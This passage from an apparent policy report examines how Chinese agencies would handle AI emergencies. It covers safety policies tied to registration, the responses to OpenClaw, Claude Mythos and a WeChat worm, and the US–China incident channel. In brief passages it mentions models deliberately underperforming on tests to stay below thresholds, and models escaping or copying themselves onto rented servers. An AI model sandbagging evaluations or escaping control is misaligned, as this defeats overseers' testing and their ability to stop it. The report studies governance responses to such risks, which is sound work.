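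The proposal would make the policies compulsory through the existing registration system. Providers would add to the documents they already keep a safety policy that sets several thresholds above the current model's abilities, with extra safeguards for each. They would also run tests for catastrophic risks alongside the existing 31, perhaps using a set that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed. Registration would depend on both the policy and the tests. This is practical because the CAC would not need a new licensing system and companies would have a strong commercial reason to comply.

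The paper also suggests measures for each of the four phases of emergency response. The last column of the table gives inferences about which outside help each would need.

| Phase | Examples of measures | Outside help needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Safeguards tied to thresholds; a direct channel between developers and government | An agency to answer the calls |
| Monitoring and early warning | Regular capability tests; watching data centres for rogue copies | Cloud companies and an agency to coordinate them |
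| Response and rescue | Restricting public and internal access; reporting to regulators | Cloud companies to cut off computing power; a regulator to receive the report |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigations that do not assign blame; regular drills | Agencies that take part in the drills |

Most of the benefit would come in the first two phases. If a model passed a threshold for hacking ability, the developer would know which safeguards to apply before anyone attacked a power grid. Officials would also have a record of what the model could do, which could save hours if it later escaped.

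The policies would depend on the quality of the tests, though, which may be getting less reliable. Models that deliberately do worse, like those described in TC260's box, could stay under a threshold. The paper accepts that the policies would work less well against unforeseen threats, and that companies auditing themselves might report too little.

Voluntary promises also have a mixed record. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Three of them were Chinese, and none of those three had done so by December 2025. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to put such policies into binding rules, and the argument seems right for China too.

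Registration would apply only when a company wanted to offer a model to the public, so a company with no public service could avoid it, a problem the paper does not resolve. A company that offered a chatbot would have a policy on file, which could also cover models still in development if the rules required that. But a company might use its most capable model privately for a year before asking to register it, and the government would then receive the results a year late.

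The proposal also does not specify which agency would receive the results, referring only to "relevant government authorities", as many Chinese emergency documents do. If the tests became part of registration, the results would go to the CAC by default. This would work fairly well for results about hacking, since the CAC could ask CNCERT to assess the danger. Results about pathogens would be more useful to the health authorities, and state security would probably want to know about any model that a foreign spy might steal. China's technical evaluation bodies could explain the results to all of these agencies but could not order a company to stop.

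Sending every result to every agency would also be a poor solution, because a detailed report on how a model helped make a pathogen would itself be dangerous. The CAC would need rules on who may see each result and which results are urgent. A reviewer might reasonably take weeks over an ordinary registration file, but a result showing that a model could copy itself to other servers might need a decision the same day. The proposal sets no deadline for getting such a result to someone who could order a shutdown.

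## Agency reactions to OpenClaw, Claude Mythos and the WeChat worm in 2026

Three AI scares in 2026 give some evidence of which Chinese agencies act first in practice. OpenClaw, an AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese offices early in the year. Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, is unusually good at hacking. The third was a worm, a self-spreading program that a small California company built with AI to show that it could take over WeChat accounts. None caused a disaster, and no agency publicly took charge of any of them.

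### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. A user types an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent carries it out by opening files, calling outside services and installing extensions. This requires broad permissions, so an attacker who takes control of the agent may also gain control of much of the computer. Chinese users nicknamed OpenClaw "the lobster" (龙虾).

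The industry ministry, MIIT, gave the earliest known official warning, on 5 February. It had found people running OpenClaw with weak security settings, according to VOI's *China Warns of OpenClaw Security Threat*, which cites Reuters. The ministry asked organisations to check which of their systems were open to the internet and to tighten logins and access, but it did not ban the software.

CNCERT, the emergency response team under the CAC, followed nearly five weeks later, on 10 March, with a warning about OpenClaw's high permissions and weak default settings. By then the main Chinese cloud platforms were offering one-click setup of the agent, according to GMT8 Press' *National Internet Emergency Response Center issues a security risk warning for OpenClaw* (2026). *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026), a summary by CNCERT's Thai counterpart, ThaiCERT, lists stolen passwords and business data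 among the dangers and finance and energy among the sectors at risk.

Restrictions came at almost the same time. By 11 March, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices. For some employees, the ban also covered personal phones on the company network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) adds that several organisations had to report existing installations to their superiors for checks and possible removal. It is unclear which agency sent the notices.

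Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports two more warnings that week. MIIT's vulnerability database published security guidelines for OpenClaw, and the central bank separately warned about AI in finance. GMT8 Press' *National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center* (2026) reports that on 13 March a research centre under MIIT raised concerns about weak permission controls and missing security audits in industry, where companies were starting to use OpenClaw in design, production and management.

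The number of warnings within four days suggests that the agencies were at least watching each other. A senior office may have told them all to act, or one warning may have prompted the next. Each agency mostly addressed the organisations it already supervised, and none announced that it was leading the others. Miao Wei's proposal for an AI emergency mechanism involving several departments appeared on 11 March, while the warnings were being issued, but it is not clear that OpenClaw prompted it.

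The notices to banks and agencies were probably the most effective step. They needed no emergency powers, because the state was telling its own employees what to install. This method can work for office copies of OpenClaw because each has an owner who can report and delete it. It would do little about an escaped model renting servers under a false name, because no owner would come forward.

### Claude Mythos

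Mythos can find software flaws quickly, which helps defenders fix them and attackers exploit them. The clearest reaction from a senior Chinese official came on 13 September, when Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in an article about AI risks. Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

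Regulators, banks and security companies may well have reacted months earlier. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that frontier models could change cyber operations within months. Chinese agencies presumably saw the same signs and would have had little reason to announce which of their systems they were hurrying to fix.

Chinese regulators also lack some of their usual tools against a foreign model. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, so the CAC has no registration to withdraw, and MIIT cannot disconnect servers in the United States. Their remaining options are defensive. MIIT can collect reports of flaws and press companies to fix them, the police and the CAC can check critical infrastructure, and the Ministry of State Security (MSS) can try to identify the model's users. They can do this without a lead agency, at least until an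 attack succeeds.

The developer may be the first to notice an attacker. Days before Chen's article, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to largely automate its search for software flaws. According to Martin, the group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Chinese police could easily reach people in Hunan, but Anthropic appears to have no duty under Chinese rules to tell the police.

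### The WeChat worm

WeChat and its Chinese version, Weixin, together had about 1.44 billion monthly accounts at the end of June 2026, according to 凤凰网's *美国安全公司用AI发现微信内核存在严重漏铜，通告腾讯后已修正* (2026). That summer Calif, a security company in Palo Alto, used AI to find a flaw in how the app handled voice calls. An attacker on a user's friend list could call that user and take over the account within seconds, while the phone was still ringing. The attacker could then use the account to call the user's contacts and take over their accounts in the same way.

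Calif's *WeWorm* (2026) reports that the first working attack took about two days and the worm took one more week. A worm on this scale used to take a larger team months. The table follows Calif's timeline, except for the last row.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 July | Calif reports the flaw to Tencent, which owns WeChat |
| 25–28 July | Calif's WeChat accounts are under a ban |
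| 11 August | Calif finishes a demonstration worm for iPhones and Android phones |
| 21 August | Tencent releases new versions of the app that mitigate the flaw |
| 26 August | Tencent tells Calif that it is assessing the issue |
| 28 August | Calif confirms that a fix on Tencent's servers protects all users |
| 4 September | Tencent confirms that an attacker could have exploited the flaw remotely |
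| 8 September | Calif publishes its findings |
| 9 September | The foreign ministry takes a question about the worm |

Tencent acted first, fixing the flaw before the public heard about it. Users did not have to update anything, and neither Tencent nor the researchers found evidence that anyone had misused the flaw, according to *AI-Built "WeWorm" Threat Exposed as Tencent Patches WeChat Vulnerability* (2026). But the fix took five weeks to reach everyone, which is reasonably fast for a flaw that only Calif and Tencent know about but would be much too slow if the worm were already spreading.

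The Chinese government said very little. When an AFP reporter asked about the worm, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied, "I'm not familiar with the specifics", and added that China opposes the malicious use of AI (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, 2026). Neither the CAC nor MIIT appears to have announced any step of its own.

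MIIT should still have known about the flaw. Companies must report flaws in their own products to the ministry within two days, and WeChat almost certainly counts as such a product. Tencent's deadline was 26 July if the two days ran from Calif's report, or 6 September if they ran from Tencent's own confirmation, and both dates fell before Calif went public. Nobody has said publicly whether Tencent reported the flaw.

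The CAC's incident reporting measures probably did not apply, because they require actual harm and the worm only attacked Calif's test phones. In a real outbreak, the worm could have passed the threshold for the "especially major" grade, which is 100 million people's personal information, by taking over about 7% of WeChat's accounts. An outbreak could also have been harder to report, because WeChat is one of the ways to report an incident to the CAC.

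In such an outbreak, the CAC would have a good claim to coordinate the response, and either it or MIIT might tell Tencent to switch off voice calls. Only Tencent's engineers could switch them off, and they would be the most likely to know whether the fix worked.

### What the order of events can and cannot show

MIIT was the first agency known to comment on OpenClaw, a company dealt with the worm, and the minister of state security made the clearest senior statement on Mythos. These responses fit the written rules fairly well, under which MIIT collects reports of software flaws, suppliers must fix their own products, and the MSS handles foreign threats. They are decent evidence that a company or technical body, rather than a Party commission, would give the first warning about a technical danger.

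The three cases cannot show who would take command in a disaster, because nobody died, no city lost power, and the agencies could work through their usual channels. Senior leaders had no evident need to form a headquarters or choose between the CAC and the police. An agency that quickly publishes advice about settings may have no role in deciding whether to shut down a data centre.

Agencies may also have acted in a different order from the one the public saw. The police could have been investigating OpenClaw attacks in January, or the CAC could have phoned Tencent every day in August, without telling the public. Kevin Xu, who runs a technology fund in the United States, told AFP that AI safety problems "don't get litigated or go viral in public in China". He still thought cyberattacks by AI agents acting without human oversight would be among the government's biggest concerns (AFP, *AI 'warning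 shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, 2026).

For the same reason, the lack of a visible coordinator is weak evidence that there was none. Public contradictions between the agencies would be stronger evidence, but there do not seem to have been any.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen's article appeared in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), a magazine that the CAC runs. 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that the CAC had listed five AI risks at a press conference twelve days before Chen's article. The speaker was Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, which also does the work of the CAC's national emergency office. The CAC's standards committee released version 3.0 of its safety framework the day after Chen's article.

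The timing suggests that the two agencies cooperate at least on public messages, since an intelligence minister would be unlikely to write for another agency's magazine without its agreement. It does not show whether their technical staff share warnings outside working hours.

*中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (Gelonghui 格隆汇, 2026) summarises the six risks. The last column of the table is an inference from the agencies' existing duties, not a list of roles Chen assigned.

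| Risk | What Chen describes | Who might lead if it became an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile groups use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours | CAC, with the police |
| Cyberattacks | Models such as Mythos make it cheaper to find flaws and attack infrastructure | CAC, with the police or the MSS |
| Espionage and leaks | Foreign spies mine Chinese data; outsiders take over devices through OpenClaw | MSS |
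| Technology monopoly | Other countries restrict exports and keep their models closed | Probably nobody, since this is a trade dispute |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, automated decisions that nobody answers for | CAC or the police, depending on the harm |
| Warfare | AI helps to choose targets, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran | Central Military Commission |

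Chen puts political security first. He notes that more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026, and fears that enemies could use AI to turn some of them against the Party. His second risk is the closest to a frontier AI emergency. He writes that hacking is entering a phase of "AI versus AI" (Martin's translation), in which some countries and organisations can find flaws in bulk, link them into an attack and carry it out automatically.

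The six dangers in Chen's article do not include loss of control or a pathogen made with AI's help, and almost all of them involve a human adversary. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, similarly finds that Chen sees AI mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and rivalry between states. The CAC's framework, by contrast, treats loss of control as a core risk. If a Chinese model escaped because of a mistake in training, Chen's article would give the MSS little basis for asking to lead the response.

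Chen mainly proposes speeding up a "system for preventing and controlling AI security risks", as translated in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026). Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) connects Chen's article with the Five-Year Plan's reforms to modernise the national security system. That places AI risk in the MSS's own field, as one might expect from its minister.

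The proposal also closely follows Xi Jinping's public position. At the World AI Conference on 17 July, Xi repeated his 2025 call for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, according to Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026). Chen presumably had the same three measures in mind. Neither Martin nor Bloomberg reports that Chen asked for new powers for the MSS, and both would probably have mentioned such a request.

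The system still seemed unfinished in December. *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, a *People's Daily* article by Zhang Hongshi (张洪石) (2026), called for regular consultation about AI risks, joint supervision by several departments and emergency drills. Zhang also wanted responsibility for each task assigned to a specific post, with a named official accountable for it. Zhang heads a provincial research academy and does not speak for the leadership, but there would be little reason to call for these measures if they all already worked well. Unlike Chen, Zhang lists loss of control among the risks to public safety.

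The police ministry's cybersecurity bureau also published a notice on generative AI security on 6 December, which refers to the police's own rules for cyberspace, according to Cailian Press (财联社) (2026) in *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全 需要我们共同维护*.

### The Central National Security Commission

If Beijing treated an AI emergency mainly as a national security threat, the Central National Security Commission could take charge. The Party decided to create it in November 2013, and Xi has chaired it from the start. When it met in May 2023, its vice chairs were Premier Li Qiang, the legislature's head Zhao Leji, and Cai Qi, who also oversees the cyberspace system. The Party has not published a full list of members, and state media rarely report the meetings.

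The 2015 National Security Law gives the best public account of the commission's powers, though it refers only to a "central national security leading body". This body makes national security decisions, sets strategy and coordinates major matters. When a major event endangers national security, Article 63 requires central departments and local governments to start their emergency plans under the body's unified arrangements.

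This is stronger authority than the CAC's "overall coordination". With Xi as chair, the commission could settle any dispute between the CAC, MIIT and the police. Formally, however, only the legislature, its standing committee or the State Council can declare a state of emergency or order a mobilisation under Article 64.

The law doesn't specify how many people must be at risk before an event counts, how quickly the commission must meet, or who acts for it overnight, though the commission may have detailed internal rules for all of this. Public information also doesn't show clearly how its arrangements would fit with the national headquarters described in the 2025 emergency plan. The same few leaders would probably make the decisions in both bodies, with Cai Qi carrying information between them.

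AI has been on the commission's agenda since at least May 2023, when it called for better governance of AI security and approved a document on monitoring and early warning of national security risks. The commission might also learn from MIIT's reports to the national data security mechanism that a model had been stolen, even if neither the CAC nor the MSS had noticed.

### The case for and against command by the security services

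The commission consists of top Party leaders, and the MSS is one of several ministries that advise them. If the commission took command, they could easily choose the CAC, the police or a vice premier, rather than the MSS, to run the response.

The best argument for expecting the MSS to lead is that it can already give certain emergency orders. When it finds a cyberattack linked to espionage, it normally has to inform the responsible departments and let them deal with it. But Article 36 of the Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, makes an exception for urgent cases in which delay would seriously harm national security. The MSS can then order an organisation to fix a flaw, stop transmitting data or suspend a service, while informing the other departments.

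The law's definition of espionage includes cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by foreign spy organisations and their agents. If the MSS believed a foreign service had sent an AI agent into the power grid, it could order a cloud company to suspend the agent's servers without waiting for the CAC, which could matter more in the first hour than the rules on who leads the response.

Intelligence could also give the MSS an advantage. The ministry may know which foreign groups have access to a model like Mythos, and security companies report software flaws directly to it. Leaders who feared an attack by another country would want its assessment early, and the first agency to explain an event often influences the response.

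The case against the MSS leading is stronger for most kinds of AI emergency. The published national emergency plan gives the MSS no role. Its urgent powers depend on a link to espionage, and a model that escaped by accident would have no such link. The ministry has no hospitals, fire crews or repair teams. It is also used to secrecy, while a national response would need thousands of engineers, doctors and local officials to know quickly what was happening.

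The MSS might also hold back details of a software flaw that its own spies were using. A senior leader could overrule it, but would first have to know about the conflict of interest. Martin notes that Chen's article does not discuss how China uses AI in its own cyber operations.

The MSS would probably lead the search for a foreign attacker while another body ran the wider response. The commission is more likely to be involved, especially if the attack hit critical infrastructure or seemed to come from the United States. In an accidental loss of control, the CAC has a better claim to lead than the MSS. So do the health authorities in an outbreak of disease, though the MSS could have a large role behind the scenes if it suspected a foreign plot.

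The Hunan case shows that the first suspicion could easily be wrong. If a grid company found an intrusion and recognised it as the work of an American model, the MSS might reasonably suspect an American attack, use its urgent powers and classify the evidence. If the culprits turned out to be two students, the case would belong to the police, who would then have to ask the MSS for the files.

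## The US–China AI incident channel and who would speak for China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. As of early December, China does not appear to have named the agency that would run its end. The first news of an AI emergency in China could come from abroad. An American developer might discover one of its models running uncontrolled on Chinese servers before anyone in China noticed, or American officials might trace an attack on US hospitals to a model in Hangzhou.

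### What the two governments agreed

At trade talks in New York on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). The proposal left out export controls on chips, and a day later China had not said whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Both governments had announced the channel by the end of that week, when Xi Jinping finished a state visit to Washington.

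*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the US and Chinese announcements, which are short and nearly identical. The White House referred to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", a next exchange "by November 2026" and a channel for "SI incidents". The State Council's English text instead uses "AI Dialogue", "in November 2026" and "AI incidents".

"Super intelligence" (SI) is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Chinese official reports still use "AI". The difference is probably harmless, but it could cause trouble if an official later took "SI incidents" to mean only incidents with the most advanced models, because a fairly ordinary AI agent can also do a lot of damage.

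The lack of detail is a bigger problem. The public texts do not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents count or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent has described the channel as a way for each government to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. That description leaves it unclear who should call if criminals in a third country modify a Chinese open-weight model and use it to attack an American bank.

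Chinese state media have noticed the same gaps. In early October, the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian wrote in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the November talks should settle questions including which incidents to report, how fast, what information to share and what to do if one side fails to report. Someone on the Chinese side of the negotiations told the account that time had been very short, so the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The account also mentioned models that escape or go out of control, so at least some people close to the talks seem to have loss of control in mind.

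In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The Ministry of State Security could easily make that mistake if it found an American model inside a Chinese power grid. A call from Washington might correct the mistake within minutes if whoever answered could reach the investigators.

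The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An incident with a military AI system might therefore go through a different channel, and the public texts do not explain how the two channels would connect.

### The exchange due in November

Neither government appears to have announced that the November exchange took place. On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides were still setting up the channel, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). He expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, and expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

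Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi called for closer communication on AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control. The account mentions neither the channel nor a round of the dialogue. The next day, Bessent said one of the trip's main achievements was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On 24 November, a caption in a Caixin column, Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the exchange as set for November.

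Officials may have met privately in Shenzhen, or the exchange may have been postponed. There is so far no public record of who led either delegation. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be a natural occasion for an announcement.

Bessent would almost certainly lead for the United States. China's lead is harder to predict because the country has sent a different part of its government to each major international meeting on AI.

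| Meeting | Who represented China |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, United Kingdom, 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology |
| First US–China AI dialogue, Geneva, May 2024 | Yang Tao of the foreign ministry |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, who oversees industry |
| Trade talks that included AI, New York, September 2026 | Vice Premier He Lifeng, who oversees finance and US trade |

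Trade officials have the best recent claim to speak for China. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that He Lifeng led the Chinese team in New York, where the two sides also discussed AI. Four days later, the commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The September texts included a promise of a "next" exchange, which suggests both governments counted New York as the first.

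The foreign ministry has also been involved. In May it announced that Xi and Trump had agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 28 September its spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was willing to stay in contact through the intergovernmental dialogue, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

On 8 October, however, a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking China's "competent department" (主管部门) without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). This is some evidence that the foreign ministry isn't running the dialogue, since Mao would more likely have said there was nothing to announce yet if it were, though spokespeople also deflect questions they would rather not answer.

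In an emergency, He Lifeng could probably get a warning to Xi quickly. As a vice premier and Politburo member, he outranks every minister, and he runs the office of the Party's economic commission, which Xi chairs. But he has no evident authority over the CAC, and someone else would have to staff the channel around the clock. That could be the commerce ministry, the finance ministry (whose vice minister Liao Min reportedly helped arrange the dialogue) or another body.

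### The 2024 dialogue in Geneva

The foreign ministry led the first attempt. On 14 May 2024 Yang Tao, head of its Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, co-chaired a meeting in Geneva with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council. The Chinese readout, which Geopolitechs translated, lists five other Chinese participants: the science ministry (MOST), the state planner (NDRC), the CAC, the industry ministry (MIIT) and the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Office.

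The CAC and MIIT were useful participants because they have the most direct influence over AI services and the networks they run on. The readout does not mention the police, state security, the emergency management ministry or the health commission. That is understandable for a general discussion of risks, but if the new channel drew on the same group, a warning about an AI-designed pathogen would not reach anyone who works on disease.

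At the meeting, the two sides exchanged views, and China complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026, before the September summit, Asia Society called this the only concrete AI understanding between the two countries.

The Geneva dialogue did not continue under the next American president. Asia Society mainly blames the choice of generalist diplomats and security officials to run it, rather than institutions with technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* similarly notes that the agencies that usually handle technical talks on AI governance did not lead for China. Better staffing might have helped, but new administrations often drop their predecessors'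 projects, so the dialogue could have ended anyway.

### The science ministry, the state planner and the arms control department

Besides the trade officials, three bodies that coordinate AI policy could plausibly answer an American call, but none has publicly documented authority to stop an AI system.

The 2023 reorganisation revived the Central Science and Technology Commission and made MOST its office. This put science policy, which had belonged mainly to the State Council, under the Party. MOST gave up some minor responsibilities, such as agricultural research, to concentrate on national strategy and on technologies that other countries could deny to China. People in China told Sheehan that the ministry should now resemble the White House's science policy office, although MOST also hands out research money.

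MOST has had less to do with AI rules since then. It led the early push for compulsory ethics reviews of sensitive research, but MIIT took the lead when these became a final regulation in 2025. The published part of the national emergency plan gives MOST no task, and no public rule appears to let it give orders to an AI company in an emergency. It would be a poor place to report an attack in progress but a good place to send a warning that models were starting to improve themselves faster than expected, because it can brief Ding Xuexiang, who chairs the science commission.

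The NDRC's role as coordinator of AI policy is harder to establish because nobody has published it. Sheehan has heard that one of its vice chairs leads a cross-government working group on AI but could not confirm this. Asia Society describes flexible task forces that borrow staff from other ministries and from local planning commissions. Such a group would be valuable in an emergency because its members would already know whom to call in each ministry. There is no public sign that it has a duty officer or can give those ministries orders.

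The NDRC's one clear emergency task in the national plan is to help keep the electricity on. It also oversees the National Data Administration, which took over some of the CAC's work on data in 2023, but that agency's job is to get more economic use out of data. The NDRC's best asset might be its connection to He Lifeng, who helped run it and then led it between 2014 and 2022. Its current head, Zheng Shanjie, is He's protégé, so if a warning reached He, he could pass it to the NDRC with one phone call.

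Within the foreign ministry, the Department of Arms Control now coordinates AI affairs. Its head has the title of coordinator for AI affairs, which Sun Xiaobo used when addressing a United Nations meeting in Xi'an in August 2026 (*Remarks by Sun Xiaobo*). Despite the title, the coordinator oversees only the foreign ministry's own work on AI. The department has no evident emergency power inside China. It could still be good at the diplomatic side of an emergency response, because it presumably knows how to word a message so that a rival government does not misread it.

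### The expertise-authority gap

Asia Society argues that governing frontier AI requires the ability to test models, authority over national security, an understanding of industrial policy, diplomatic coordination and access to top leaders. Neither the US nor China has one institution with all five. The result is the expertise-authority gap, in which those who can test models usually cannot give orders.

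China's testing talent is spread over several organisations:

- The Shanghai AI Laboratory, under Zhou Bowen, tests models for dangerous abilities and helped to write a framework for managing frontier risks.
- CAICT, the research academy under MIIT, runs tests and helps to set standards.
- The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which opened in February 2025, works under the Chinese Academy of Sciences scientist Zeng Yi, who also advises the United Nations on AI.
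- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has relevant expertise, but it is on an American trade blacklist, which could make American officials reluctant to deal with it.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of the Shanghai laboratory, CAICT, the Beijing academy and several other institutes. It is the closest thing China has to a national AI safety institute, but it does not test models itself. Sheehan finds it unclear whether the association has any power that its members did not already have.

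China might be slow to name an agency for the incident channel, judging by how it formed its AI safety association. In 2024, as the United States prepared the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, foreign contacts told China that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. According to Sheehan, parts of the bureaucracy then competed through the late summer and autumn over who would own it. They settled on an association of existing bodies, reportedly under the NDRC, and launched it in Paris in February 2025, after the network's first meeting. Agencies would have more to gain from running an emergency contact point than an association with no powers, so the competition could be at least as fierce.

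The United States has a similar problem. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has voluntary agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but it cannot block a release. Bessent's Treasury has the authority to negotiate but has only a small staff and little background in AI. In an emergency, the two people on the line might both be trade officials who need someone else to explain what the model was doing.

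Chinese evaluators would also have trouble checking an American warning. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can properly assess a model's safety without access to it, but officials in Washington tend to interpret this as a request for American technology. An executive order from June 2026 created a classified process for testing frontier models' cyberattack capabilities, so the facts China would most want might be secret. US officials might therefore send little more than a model's name, a list of suspicious network addresses and a request to act.

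The gap could matter less in an emergency than in negotiations, where both sides have to agree on tests and thresholds. A leader with authority can summon experts within an hour or two, and the national emergency plan lets a headquarters use outside specialists. The gap would do the most harm earlier, when an official with no technical background has to decide whether to wake anyone up over a strange message from a rival country.

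### Whom to call about what

Sheehan suggests choosing Chinese counterparts by subject, as the table shows. The last column is an inference from each body's mandate, because Sheehan was writing about a dialogue, not a hotline.

| Subject | Sheehan's counterpart | What it could do in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and standards for frontier models | CAC and its technical bodies | Order a service offline; have CNCERT trace an attack |
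| AI policy as a whole | NDRC | Call the ministries together |
| Where the science is heading | MOST | Explain the danger to senior leaders |
| Industrial uses and standards | MIIT | Contact telecoms and cloud companies |
| International governance | Foreign ministry and the Party's foreign affairs commission | Exchange messages with Washington |

Sheehan sees He Lifeng as Bessent's natural counterpart and the NDRC as a logical agency to lead the delegation, with the arms control department as the most likely alternative. The CAC could lead a working group on testing, but it would be unlikely to lead the whole delegation because it focuses on domestic content and seems to have little experience discussing technical rules with foreign officials.

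Asia Society largely agrees about who does what but is less convinced of the NDRC's importance, because it sees the agency as concentrating on data centres and industrial policy. It pays more attention to Cai Qi, who sits above the CAC and could become a key figure in the dialogue even if he never meets the American side. It also doubts that an arms control approach would suit talks about testing and releasing commercial models, whereas Sheehan thinks the arms control department would be better than the department that led in Geneva. Asia Society would like the talks to push China to concentrate its testing ability in a few CnAISDA members with real power.

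According to both accounts, the Chinese officials who deal most with foreigners tend to have little power at home. In an emergency, the access to leaders that Asia Society emphasizes seems more useful than the NDRC's skill at coordinating policy. Sorting counterparts by subject also works badly when the caller does not yet know the subject. An American official who has just learned that a model is behaving strangely in China may not know whether it is a cyberattack, a testing failure or a crime.

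### A warning from Washington

Suppose an American developer learns that copies of its escaped model are running on servers rented from a Chinese cloud company. It is the middle of the night in Beijing when the US government sends a warning through the new channel. The warning would have to pass through roughly six handovers.

| Handover | What published rules settle | What they leave undefined |
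|---|---|---|
| 1. Washington to China's contact point | That a channel should exist | The agency, its hours and which incidents count |
| 2. Contact point to an agency that can assess the warning | Departments should share information about possible emergencies | Which agency, and by when |
| 3. That agency to technical experts | CNCERT works under the CAC | Who calls the other evaluators, and what they may see |
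| 4. Assessing agency to the top leaders | The Party centre and the State Council decide in the gravest cases | Who briefs them, and how soon |
| 5. Leaders or agency to a body that can stop the model | The authorities can require network operators to contain an incident | Whether MIIT, the CAC or the police call the cloud company |
| 6. China back to Washington | Apparently nothing | Who may reply, and what they may disclose |

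The second handover looks weakest. China's reporting deadlines apply to the operators of harmed networks and the regulators above them, and a call from a foreign government does not trigger any of them. The cloud company may also have seen no damage to report. A desk officer at the foreign or commerce ministry could wait until morning to ask a superior what to do without missing any published deadline.

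Choosing the CAC as the contact point would largely remove this step, because the CAC already has a national emergency office and CNCERT, but Washington would have a less experienced diplomatic partner. Foreign ministry officials are used to urgent diplomacy but could only ask the CAC or MIIT for help. He Lifeng's office could reach Zhang Guoqing, and MIIT through him, fairly quickly, but it would need to call Cai Qi's side of the system separately.

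A sensible compromise would be to let diplomats or trade officials staff the channel but require them to forward every warning immediately to the CAC's emergency office and the police. China already has a similar rule at home, where the regulator of a power grid or bank must report a major incident to the CAC and the police ministry at the same time. Forwarding the warnings would add almost no work and make it much less important which ministry staffed the channel.

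The fifth handover has a better legal basis, but Chinese officials would be acting on a foreign government's word. They might reasonably wonder whether Washington wanted to learn how a Chinese cloud company responds, or to disrupt one of its customers. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has said that cooperation could start with limited, non-sensitive technical information, but that distrust could hold it back. A list of network addresses would be a good example, because CNCERT could check it without having to trust the Americans' account of the model.

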